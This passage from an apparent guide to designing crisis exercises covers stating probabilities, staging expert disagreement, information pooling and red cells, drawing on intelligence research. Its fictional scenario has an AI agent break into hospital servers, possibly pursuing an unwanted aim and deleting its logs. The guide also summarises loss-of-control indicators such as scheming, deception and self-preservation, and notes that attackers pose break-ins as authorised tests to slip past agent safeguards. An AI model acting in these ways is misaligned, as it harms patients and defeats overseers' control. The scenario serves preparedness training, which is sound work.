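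Facilitators who ask players for percentages may get better judgments if they give the players some training first. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found in a study of 1,894 national security officials that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments. Most exercises have time for this before the first inject.

### How much accuracy the words lose

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which Kennedy took as encouraging. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) recount this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* before measuring what analysts lose when they replace numbers with words.

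The researchers used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world events. Participants had given percentages, so the researchers could round each forecast to the middle of the range for the matching probability word and see how much less accurate it became. They measured error with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it does not.

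| Forecasts rounded to | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, "superforecasters" |
|---|---|---|
| The seven ICD 203 terms | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three levels (high, medium, low) | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two levels (likely or unlikely) | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters were the top 2% of participants. The percentage increases in their errors look large partly because those errors were small to begin with. Seven equal ranges reduced their accuracy much more than the seven official terms did, probably because the lowest equal range runs from 0% to 14% and puts a one-in-a-hundred chance in the same category as a one-in-eight chance.

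For everyone else, the official terms reduced accuracy very little. But the calculation assumes that a reader who sees "likely" thinks of 67.5%, the middle of its range. Wintle and colleagues' readers often did not, so the loss of accuracy with real readers is probably larger. The forecasts were also about events an average of 76 days ahead, while attribution is about something that has already happened. Friedman and colleagues expect precision to be at least as useful for judging the past, but they did not have the data to check.

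### Words, numbers or both

The main argument for stating probability in words is that a figure such as 55% could look more precise than the evidence justifies. PHIA prefers words for this reason, since most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data. Many agencies have shared this view. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in two of its main report series in 1976, later dropped them, and by 2015 was telling its analysts that it did not condone them.

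Even seven terms may be too many for some analysts. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments says only a tiny percentage used the official framework, and proposes four categories instead. This is one person's experience, but it is a reason not to assume that players know the official ranges.

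The argument for numbers is that they expose disagreements, can be added and multiplied, and let the control team check them. Resistance to numbers can also fade. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added scores out of ten to its probability words from 2004 to 2011. Staff disliked the idea at first but got used to it, and the head of the trial reported that they paid more attention to their judgments.

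For most exercises, it is best to print the number first, then the word and its official range. The exception is when an organiser wants to find out how officials handle their normal paperwork. If ministers receive reports that use "likely" with no number, the briefing should do the same, and the facilitator can ask each player to write down what they thought the word meant.

### Rewriting a flat inject

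An unhedged inject about the fictional AI agent that broke into a hospital group's servers might read, "The AI attacked the hospital deliberately." This treats the cause as settled and doesn't explain whose intention "deliberately" refers to. After four pieces of evidence, the probabilities in the designers' table were 57% for an aim the agent's operators did not want, 29% for an outside attacker and 14% for a wrong setting.

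| Explanation | Designers' figure | ICD 203 | PHIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted aim | 57% | Likely | Likely |
| Outside attacker | 29% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Wrong setting | 14% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |

The words are correct but lose some of the information. Someone who took the midpoint of each ICD 203 range would get 67.5%, 32.5% and 12.5%, which add up to 112.5%. The problem is worse before investigators found that the logs had been deleted, when the attacker explanation had a probability of 20% and the other two had 40% each. On the ICD 203 scale, both leading explanations are "unlikely", so players could easily conclude that the analysts believe none of the three.

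A calibrated version of the inject could read:

> EXERCISE ONLY. This assessment was made at 18:00 on day two. There is a 57% chance (likely, 55–80%) that the agent broke into the hospital's servers in pursuit of an aim its operators did not want. There is a 29% chance (unlikely, 20–45%) that an outside attacker was steering it, and a 14% chance (very unlikely, 5–20%) that a wrong setting made it treat the hospital as a practice target. Analysts have low confidence in this assessment because much of the agent's activity is missing from the records and only one team has examined the rest. The assessment rests mainly on three findings. The logs have been deleted, and an agent that thought it was following instructions had little reason to delete them. The agent's recorded reasoning mentions a test, which makes an outside attacker less probable, but it used login credentials that someone had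 published online, which makes one more probable. Traces of outside commands would make an attacker the leading explanation. Proof that a routine clean-up deleted the logs would make a wrong setting as probable as an unwanted aim.

The last paragraph follows ODNI's standards, under which analysts should identify signs that would change a judgment. The designers should check such claims against their table. They earlier put the chance that a search would find outside commands at 70% if there is an attacker and 5% if not, so finding them would raise the probability of an attacker from 29% to about 85%. If a routine clean-up deleted the logs and was equally likely in all three cases, the deletion would no longer count as evidence, and the probabilities would return to 20%, 40% and 40%.

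A designer who finds 57% far too exact for what is mostly guesswork could round to the nearest five. This gives 55%, 30% and 15%, which still add up to 100%, but 55% is on the border between "roughly even chance" and "likely", so the designer would have to choose one of the two terms and use it consistently.

The timing of this inject also matters, because it gives players much of the analysis they would otherwise do themselves. That is fine if they are playing ministers, who would normally receive an assessment. If the aim is to practise diagnosis, players should get the evidence first and write down their own percentages before they see anyone else's.

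### Faults to look for before the exercise

The easiest mistake is to write "may" or "could", because a sentence like "The agent may have acted by itself" is true whether the chance is 2% or 90%. In the CIA survey, the most common reading of both "might" and "could" was 50%, but only 56–66% of respondents gave an answer within ten percentage points of that. PHIA's common standards require analysts to explain what they mean by any wording from outside the yardstick.

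Kent did allow one such word, "possible", which writers could use without an adjective for something important whose odds nobody could estimate. An inject could therefore read: "It is possible that the agent has copied itself to another company's servers. Investigators cannot yet estimate the chance." Players would then know to plan for the danger, but such statements lose their force if every inject includes three of them.

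Another mistake is to state confidence instead of probability, as in "Analysts have high confidence that the AI acted deliberately." Players cannot tell whether this means a 95% chance or a 60% chance with excellent evidence. Friedman and colleagues point out the same problem in the 2017 US assessment of Russian election interference, whose key judgments gave confidence levels but used none of the probability terms in the report's own glossary. A briefing should give the probability in one sentence and the confidence level, with the reason for it, in another.

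Doubled hedges are a less obvious problem. Kent's list treated "we believe" as another way of saying "probable", so "we believe it is likely" could mean 75% of 75%, or about 56%. Kent thought that writers almost never intended this and only wanted to sound modest. Leaving out "we believe" is simpler.

Probabilities for rival explanations are often inconsistent, especially when different people write them. Suppose one inject calls an outside attacker "likely", another calls an unwanted aim "likely", and a third calls a wrong setting "unlikely". If only one of these explanations can be true, their probabilities can't total more than 100%, but even the lowest values in the three US ranges (55%, 55% and 20%) add up to 130%.

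The highest values should also add up to at least 100%. If the three explanations are "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "very unlikely", they can reach at most 45%, 20% and 20%, a total of 85%, so at least 15% is missing. This may be a mistake, or the analysts may be allowing for a cause not on the list. In the second case, the inject should include "another cause" with its own figure.

### Warning levels for loss of control

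Intelligence agencies also use a method called indications and warning, in which analysts decide beforehand what signs would suggest an approaching threat and then watch for them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, applies this method to AI. It distinguishes an indicator, a behaviour that would in theory signal loss of control, from an indication, documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred.

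The paper proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal that the system learned wrongly in training, and gradual drift in behaviour. Warning levels run from 0, for normal operation, to 5, when control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and harm is widespread. The paper argues that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. On the American scale, 5% is "remote" or "very unlikely", and a busy official may stop reading at either phrase. Printing the number is especially important for explanations like this one, which are improbable but would be catastrophic if true.

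Designers can use the indicators to write the part of an inject about what would change the assessment. For example, an agent that had rented extra servers without permission would show unauthorised acquisition of resources. But an indicator may fit several explanations. The designers of the hospital scenario considered deleted logs, which look like deception by the agent, equally probable if an attacker was responsible. Each indicator therefore needs its own row in the evidence matrix, like any other inject.

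The levels are also open to interpretation. Isolated incidents outside the laboratory belong at level 2. The description of level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. A single break-in at a hospital might show everything on that list except widespread incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) instead describes the step from level 3 to level 4 as the point where people may start to lose the ability to reverse the situation. By that test, the hospital case might never reach level 4 if staff can disconnect the agent. The control team should decide which reading applies before a player asks.

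A warning level also does not measure the probability that the AI caused a particular incident. If players read in an inject that the loss-of-control warning has risen to level 4 while they are still considering an outside attacker, most will reasonably assume that the government has ruled the attacker out.

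## How should experts who disagree be presented?

In CSIS's Russia game, one security firm blamed the Russian government for the cyberattack, while another suspected hackers who might be in Romania. A designer who writes a disagreement like this has to decide whether both firms have seen the same evidence. If they have, players need to work out why competent people interpret it differently and whose interpretation to trust. If each firm has seen only part of the evidence, players need to find out what each one has seen and combine it.

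A group can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. Ministers who ask sharp questions about an expert's reasoning may not think to ask whether an official at the table knows something the expert doesn't. If both tasks come up in the same turn, it is hard to tell in the debriefing which one went wrong, so it seems better to give each its own turn.

### Advisers who read the same evidence differently

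Suppose two experts estimate the chance that an attacker was steering an AI agent. Both could say it is between 30% and 70%, or one could say 30% and the other 70%. The midpoint is 50% in both cases, but Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, found that people generally preferred two equally believable sources that agreed on something vague to two that contradicted each other.

*Conflictive Uncertainty* tested these numbers on 100 adults in the United States and Britain, who read two bloggers' estimates about a medicine, a gamble, a share and a pair of headphones. On average, people rated the bloggers' credibility at 41 out of 100 when both said 30–70%, and at 24 when one said 30% and the other 70%. The precise chance of success people would accept in place of the uncertain one was 45% when the bloggers agreed and 38% when they did not.

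Players may attribute the disagreement to incompetence because two different precise figures can't both be right. A wide range may only mean that the question is hard, but a contradiction suggests that someone has made a mistake. A player who can't tell who made it may discount both experts. Another reason, Smithson suggests, is that a listener can agree with two vague experts but has to disagree with at least one of two who contradict each other. That could be awkward if one of the experts is a close colleague.

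Two experts who disagree may both have reasoned well. Suppose they agree that deleted logs are twice as likely if there was an attacker as if there wasn't. An expert who put the chance of an attacker at 20% before hearing about the logs should now say 33%, and one who started at 50% should say 67%. They differ only in how common they think such attacks are, and a player could find this out with one question.

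Results from professionals are mixed. Gajdos and Vergnaud report in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information* that Laure Cabantous tested professional actuaries in 2007 and confirmed that they too disliked conflict more than agreed imprecision. But in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) found no significant overall difference between the two among 80 US insurers. On average, the insurers charged 25% more for one year's cover when both advisers gave the same range, and 30% more when the advisers disagreed, than when both gave the same precise estimate. House fires were the only hazard with a significant difference, and insurers charged less for that cover when the advisers disagreed than when they agreed on a range.

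When advisory firms disagreed about house fires, 44% of the same insurers thought at least one firm had not done its work well, compared with 17% when the firms agreed on a range. For floods and hurricanes, disagreement did not increase the blame. Cabantous and colleagues suggest that insurers have plenty of data on house fires and therefore expect competent firms to reach the same figure.

Players who think computer logs always give a clear answer will probably react to disagreement as the insurers did with house fires. The facilitator can tell them beforehand that competent investigators of AI incidents disagree. After the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, OpenAI and the outside investigators gave different weight to the agents' possible motives.

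People's reactions to disagreement also depend on whether they face gains or losses, and a crisis is about losses. Smithson found that people markedly disliked conflict between sources when the possible outcome was good, but split almost evenly when it was bad. Sources that contradicted each other lost credibility in both cases. In some experiments with hypothetical losses, people even preferred disagreement to an agreed range, perhaps because they give extra weight to an expert who sounds certain. Players in an exercise may therefore readily accept conflicting advice and simply follow the more confident adviser.

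Reminding players of the experts' qualifications may help, and the timing seems to matter. In another experiment in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, people who had already seen two sources disagree then learned that both were doctors. The sources' credibility rating rose from 39 to 55. When people learned about the disagreement and the qualifications together, the rating was only 49. Two sources who agreed on a range scored about the same as the 55, but they had no stated profession. When both pairs were doctors, those who disagreed scored 51 and those who agreed scored 62. A facilitator who repeats the advisers' qualifications after they disagree can probably restore some of their lost credibility, but not all of it.

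### A pair of sample briefings

Designers can write an honest disagreement by giving both advisers the same evidence matrix except for one cell. In the hospital scenario, the designers put the chance that the agent's recorded reasoning would mention a test at 10% if an attacker was steering the agent. Raising this to 30% changes the final probability of an attacker from 29% to 55%, of an unwanted aim from 57% to 36%, and of a wrong setting from 14% to 9%. The leading explanation is now an attacker instead of an unwanted aim, although the advisers disagree about only one clue.

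With the figures rounded to the nearest five, the safety lead at the company that developed the model could tell the players:

> EXERCISE ONLY. I lead safety at the company that built the agent's model. If the model did this by itself, we will probably have to withdraw it. I think there is a 55% chance that an outside attacker was steering the agent, a 35% chance that the agent was pursuing an aim its operators did not want, and a 10% chance that a wrong setting misled it. The agent's recorded reasoning mentions a test. Attackers often describe a break-in as an authorised test to get past an agent's safeguards, so I do not treat this as evidence against an attack. I would change my mind if a full search found no outside commands.

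A government cyber analyst would then give the other reading:

> EXERCISE ONLY. I investigate cyberattacks for the government. My agency is asking parliament for powers to inspect AI models, and a rogue agent would strengthen its case. I think there is a 55% chance that the agent was pursuing an aim its operators did not want, a 30% chance that an outside attacker was steering it, and a 15% chance that a wrong setting misled it. The agent's recorded reasoning mentions a test. The attackers I have investigated rarely mentioned one, but an agent trying to cheat on a test probably would. I would change my mind if a full search found traces of outside commands.

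Each adviser's conclusion suits their employer, so players will be tempted to dismiss both arguments because of who makes them. They would do better to ask how often attackers use the story about an authorised test, and the control team should have an answer ready. The designers could also swap the two conclusions, but a safety lead who blames the company's own model would be very persuasive, perhaps more than the evidence justifies.

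Players who listen to the last sentence of each briefing will notice that both advisers want the same search. By the designers' figures, finding nothing would cut the safety lead's estimated probability of an attacker from 55% to below 30%, and finding commands would persuade the analyst that there was an attacker. Players can order the search without first deciding which expert is better.

### Matching the advisers, and keeping them apart

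If one adviser outranks the other or speaks for twice as long, the organiser can't tell whether players chose the better argument or the more impressive person. Both sample briefings are 110 words long and cover the same points in the same order.

The number of separate arguments probably matters more than the word count. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people fail to correct for repetition, so an adviser who makes one point three times may seem to have three points. Designers should cut repetition from both scripts and tell the people playing the advisers not to repeat arguments when they answer questions.

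The advisers should have similar seniority and introductions of similar length, and both should appear in person or both on video. They should sound equally sure of themselves unless their confidence is part of the test. A colleague who has not seen the evidence matrix can watch a rehearsal and say which adviser was more convincing. If the colleague picks the adviser with the better voice, the two advisers can swap parts. An organiser with several groups should also vary who speaks last, because participants often give the most weight to the latest information.

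Advisers who have the same evidence should not confer before they speak, because they may settle on a compromise and leave the players no disagreement to judge. It helps to let players question them together afterwards. Asking "Which piece of evidence do you two read differently?" would quickly uncover the disputed clue. Each adviser needs a short note on what they may concede, or the better debater may persuade the other and end the ambiguity in the first turn.

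In some governments, the two advisers would have to produce a joint paper. An exercise can reproduce this by letting them confer during a break and return with an agreed text. This is a realistic test, but it requires players to notice what the compromise left out rather than weigh an open disagreement.

### Advisers who each hold part of the evidence

Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence about the July 2026 intrusion for several days before combining it. A designer can recreate this by putting different evidence in each player's packet, but groups are usually bad at combining such evidence.

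Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose one of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read only two of A's good points and all four of A's bad points, but all four of B's good points and only one of B's bad points. Most members would therefore start out preferring B, although the group together had enough information to see that A was better.

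Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reports that 83% of groups chose candidate A when every member had read all the information. Fewer than one in five did when each member had only part of it. These groups tended to pick the candidate who had the most support before the discussion, and what members remembered afterwards suggested that talking had preserved their one-sided views. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile.

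Stasser and Titus's explanation is partly arithmetic. Suppose each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one member knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a 76% chance, because any of them might mention it. People also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer.

*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012 and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision in a hidden profile than when every member had all the information. Researchers design these tasks to mislead the group, so the figure does not show how often real crises have this structure. But the conditions of a crisis exercise probably make the problem worse. According to the University of Kansas's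 *Shared Information Bias*, groups focus more on what everyone knows when time is short, and the bias is strongest when the task is ambiguous and calls for judgment.

A designer can create a hidden profile by accident. Suppose three players are trying to decide whether an attacker or a wrong setting caused an incident, and they start with even odds. All three see a clue that favours an attacker by 3 to 1. Each also has a different private clue that favours a wrong setting by 2 to 1. Each player should then put the chance of an attacker at 60%. But the four clues together favour a wrong setting by 8 to 3, so the chance of an attacker is actually 27%. If nobody mentions their private clue, the group will agree on the less probable explanation, and may feel more certain because everyone agrees.

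The designers should therefore use the evidence matrix to work out what each player would conclude alone and what the group would conclude together. They can make the exercise easier by giving everyone one of the private clues. The two players who still have a private clue would then put the probability of an attacker at 43%, so most of the group would start out favoring the correct explanation. Any clue essential to the exercise should go to at least two players.

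People whom the group already regards as capable tend to raise private information more readily, so a clue is less likely to come up if the most junior player has it. Giving it to that player is a good choice only if the organiser wants to see whether the chair asks everyone.

PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* summarises a 2004 review which found that people mention more of what only they know if they are told to recall relevant information before the meeting. In an exercise, facilitators could give players two minutes to write down what they know that others may not. An organiser who wants to see whether officials would share the evidence unprompted should save this step for turn two.

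It makes sense to focus on the private clues rather than on how long the group spends on familiar ones. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups focused on information everyone had, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Some groups will choose badly even when every clue comes out, because people judge new facts in light of the answer they already prefer. The facilitator can reduce this risk by collecting everyone's evidence before asking anyone to name a cause.

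Players with private evidence should be free to confer during the exercise, since the organiser wants to observe those discussions, but they should not compare packets before it starts.

### When two speakers make the odds look even

Matching two advisers carefully can create false balance, the impression that a question is evenly disputed when the evidence favours one side. Players who hear the safety lead and the analyst may average their estimates. They would then put the probability of an attacker at about 43% and of an unwanted aim at 45%, although the designers' own figures are 29% and 57%. A red cell can have the same effect, because it argues for an explanation however strong or weak the evidence is.

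The best evidence on false balance comes from research on news reports. In 2013, Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke gave 327 people different articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism. Those whose article presented claims both for and against the link were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

Derek Koehler's 2016 experiments suggest that telling people how many experts are on each side is not enough to show them how much the experts agree. Everyone saw a full count of how many experts on a panel took each side, and some people also read comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts and distinguished less clearly between issues on which the panel nearly agreed and issues that divided it.

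A plain statement of where the weight of the evidence lies may work better. Megan Imundo and David Rapp reported in 2022 that such statements reduced the effect of false balance in articles about climate change. In an exercise, a neutral official such as a chief scientist could speak after both advisers and explain which reading most specialists accept, and why. The organiser can also give the minority view less time, or present it as a dissent within a longer majority briefing. These methods deliberately present the two views unequally, so they are better suited to exercises that test how players respond to the crisis than to those that test how players judge experts.

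All three experiments used ordinary readers, and the vaccine and climate studies dealt with subjects on which scientists had reached a consensus over many years. Two days after an AI incident, there may be no consensus for a chief scientist to report. The designers therefore have to decide how specialists in the fictional world would divide, and record the split in the control team's notes with the ground truth. If specialists would divide nine to one, two matched speakers will mislead the players unless someone corrects the impression. Two matched speakers are accurate if the split is even, and a neutral official who leaned towards one of them would then distort the evidence.

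## Does a red cell arguing another explanation help?

A red cell can probably get players to consider a second explanation, but experiments give little reason to expect that it will lead them to the right one. Its members argue for an explanation because the organiser assigned it to them, whether or not they believe it. People seem to think harder when they face someone who sincerely disagrees, so a facilitator should look for such a person before assigning someone the role.

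### From the devil's advocate to the CIA Red Cell

The Catholic Church created the original devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts that the Church dropped the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it replaced the appointed critic with a sincere one, inviting the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her.

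Intelligence agencies adopted the practice to challenge views that their analysts held too comfortably. The best-known attempt began in 1975, when a board of outside advisers to President Ford came to believe that official estimates understated Soviet progress on nuclear weapons. The board wanted outsiders to check whether the same secret data supported other conclusions. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), CIA director William Colby rejected the idea, but his successor, George Bush, accepted it in 1976, when Ford faced a strong election challenge from the right of his own party.

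Team B consisted of three outside panels. One studied Soviet air defences against low-flying aircraft, another studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims. The agencies' own analysts, Team A, wrote that year's official estimate.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) found that the two technical panels had worked well, with real give-and-take, but that the panel on Soviet aims had not. Its members all came from one end of the range of expert opinion, which the committee thought settled the outcome in advance. They spent much of their effort criticising old estimates, although the advisory board and the CIA's director had agreed that the panel would write alternatives to parts of the current one. The agencies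 made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate "prestigious and articulate" opponents. Garbled details then leaked to the press.

Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Daniel Moynihan replied that people who want to test an official view should naturally choose critics who disagree with it. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee could not judge the quality of two arguments while refusing to say which was correct. That is a serious problem for anyone evaluating real intelligence, but exercise designers can avoid it by deciding in advance what is true in the scenario.

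The advisers did have grounds for concern. CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* recounts that the 1964 estimate predicted 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, and that the actual number was 1,371. But Team B seems to have overcorrected. The encyclopaedia article *Team B* quotes the historian Raymond Garthoff's verdict that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* cites Anne Hessing Cahn's finding that some of the CIA figures Team B attacked, particularly on military spending, were already too high. National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends the exercise, arguing that some of the analytical faults Team B identified persist in American assessments.

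Experts on the missile accuracy panel could make progress because evidence could show one side to be wrong, but evidence could not settle the other panel's argument about what Soviet leaders wanted. A debate about whether an AI agent "meant" to cause harm can easily become just as hard to settle, so a red cell should have to name something that investigators could check.

The CIA later made dissent a permanent job when its director, George Tenet, set up the CIA Red Cell just after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Red Cell is a small group that writes short, deliberately unconventional papers. In a 2010 paper published by WikiLeaks, the group asked what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. Readers know these papers are meant to provoke thought, so they do not compete with the official assessment as Team B's report did.

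### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Researchers have mostly compared two ways of organising disagreement. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks the group's preferred position, while in dialectical inquiry they also argue for an alternative. A red cell that presents another cause is closer to dialectical inquiry, although people often call it a devil's advocate.

Charles Schwenk combined the early experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise the result as showing that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, report that both methods had improved group performance over unchallenged expert advice.

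Neither devil's advocacy nor dialectical inquiry is clearly better for an exercise. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. The groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to plan. In a two-hour session, the extra time could matter as much as the better assumptions.

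Nemeth doubted that an assigned critic would be as effective as a sincere one. In a first experiment, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss compensation for an injured person. Everyone initially favoured a low payment, and the messages they saw from the others were scripted. One scripted "member" made the same arguments for a high payment each time, in some groups apparently out of conviction and in others because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

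When participants then listed their thoughts, those who had faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their own position. The assigned critic seemed to help them convince themselves that they had been right.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a better devil's advocate would solve this. Participants discussed a management problem in a group, then suggested as many solutions as they could. The advocate's real opinion was unknown, the opposite of the assigned argument, or the same as it. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three versions. Even an advocate whom everyone knew to believe the argument did worse than someone who made the same argument without being asked. Nemeth's explanation is that people treat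 a role-player differently, partly because nobody can persuade a role-player to change position.

These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because an appointed critic can be better than no critic and still worse than a real dissenter. The studies also measured different things. Nemeth's participants listed thoughts and solutions, and neither task tested whether they could identify the true cause of an event. Players in a crisis exercise can also question a red cell face to face, which may make it more engaging than scripted messages on a screen, or may make it more obvious that the red cell is acting.

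Combining real and assigned dissent looks more promising. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three divide money between two options over several decisions. An assigned devil's advocate reduced escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep backing a losing choice, in groups whose members had preferred different options from the start. Crisis players face a similar temptation once they have publicly blamed someone, so it makes sense to invite players with different views and not rely on the cell for all the disagreement.

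### Scoring the evidence against each explanation

Another way to make people consider rival explanations is to give them a scoring method instead of an opponent. Richards Heuer developed one such method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), for intelligence analysts. It uses a grid like the designers' evidence matrix, but analysts fill it in by rating how consistent each item of evidence is with each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).

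In the unusual final step, analysts add up only the negative ratings and prefer the explanation with the fewest points against it. If four items of evidence strongly support an explanation and a fifth strongly contradicts it, that explanation scores −2. Another explanation with almost no support but only one mild contradiction scores −1, so it is preferred. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, criticise this rule because it discards evidence in favour of an explanation. The designers' matrix avoids the problem by using probabilities, which reflect the evidence for and against each explanation.

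Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them early in their careers. They randomly assigned half to train in ACH and use it, while the others worked however they liked. Each analyst judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him, such as his language and age. The researchers could calculate the right answer, a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda tribe.

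| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Only the difference in rating the evidence was statistically significant. ACH helped analysts see which facts were useful, but this did not lead to better answers. Both groups did only slightly better than random guessing, which would have had an average error of 33 points.

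The last row comes from *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), which examined the written work of the same 50 people and so is not an independent test. It helps to explain the disappointing result. Only three ACH users took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the others. Only five followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each tribe, and nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own grid. The experiment therefore tested ACH as newly trained people use it, which is also how players in a crisis exercise would use it.

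Independent evidence supports this. In an experiment published in 2019, Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches, using a case adapted from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons. ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) or the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. The study had a good chance of detecting a large benefit but would probably have missed a medium-sized one. The possibility of deception had the most influence on participants' judgments of how credible information was, and it is also a concern when an AI agent may have forged its records.

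*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covered six experiments and found that the technique (ACH) had little or no overall benefit to judgment, and possibly did some harm. Mandel co-wrote the review, so it is not a fully independent assessment of his own results. However, Dhami and colleagues describe a small study of 24 people in which ACH reduced confirmation bias in those without experience of analysis, but not in those with it. Ministers and company executives may be more like the inexperienced group.

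Players may also need less correction than organisers expect. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) found that most of 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias. In a separate sample of university students and staff, an ACH-style grid did not make participants more sensitive to how credible the evidence was.

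None of these studies tested senior officials working as a group, under a deadline and in front of a chair they wanted to impress. Groups can share knowledge that individuals lack, but their members can also defer to rank. The method failed with trained analysts on a tidy paper exercise, so it would be optimistic to expect it to make ministers more accurate in a messier one.

Mandel and colleagues cut the error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts. A facilitator can do this in a few minutes. If a player gives three explanations probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40%, the total is 50 points too high, so the facilitator subtracts about 17 points from each before averaging the group's figures. This won't help if the same misleading inject has fooled everyone.

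### Running a red cell

The experiments and the Team B episode suggest a fairly simple procedure. Two or three people are enough for the red cell, including one who understands the technology. They should be about as senior as whoever presents the leading explanation. They should preferably come from outside the group that has to make the decision, since a minister cannot fill that role while spending the turn arguing an assigned case.

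The red cell should receive the same injects as the players and no private evidence. Otherwise, the organiser can't tell whether the argument or a new fact changed the players' minds. The cell also should not know the ground truth, because people who know their explanation is correct may argue with suspicious confidence, and those who know it is wrong may hold back. The control team should check the cell's statement only against the injects already released. If the team struck out every claim that contradicts the ground truth, the cell could work out the answer from the corrections.

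In an hour-long turn, the cell might take 15 to 20 minutes:

1. After discussing the evidence, each player privately writes down a probability for each explanation. The facilitator identifies the leading one.
2. If a player already prefers another explanation, the facilitator invites that player to make the case in their own words, without calling it a role. If nobody does, the red cell speaks.
3. The speaker has five minutes, and players have five more for questions.
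4. The chair states the strongest point in the case, says what evidence outweighs it, and decides whether to order the check that the speaker proposes.
5. Players write down their probabilities again and then choose a response.

These times are a rule of thumb. It matters more that the red cell speaks after players have formed a view, so that it has something to challenge, and before they announce a decision, after which changing their minds would mean admitting a mistake.

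The cell should produce a single page with the best case for its explanation, the weakest point in that case, and an observation that would help decide between it and the leading one. In the hospital scenario, players currently think it most likely that the agent was pursuing an aim its operators did not want. A cell that has to argue for a wrong setting could say:

> EXERCISE ONLY. The organisers asked us to make the best case that a wrong setting caused this break-in. We have seen the same evidence as you and do not know the answer. The agent's recorded reasoning mentions a test, which is what we would expect if it believed the hospital was a practice target. It used credentials that anyone could find online, and an agent in a test would have no reason to avoid them. The deleted logs are the strongest evidence against our case, although a routine clean-up may have removed them. We suggest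 asking the company for the list of targets in the agent's original task file. If the hospital is on it, a wrong setting is probably to blame. If it is not, our explanation becomes very unlikely.

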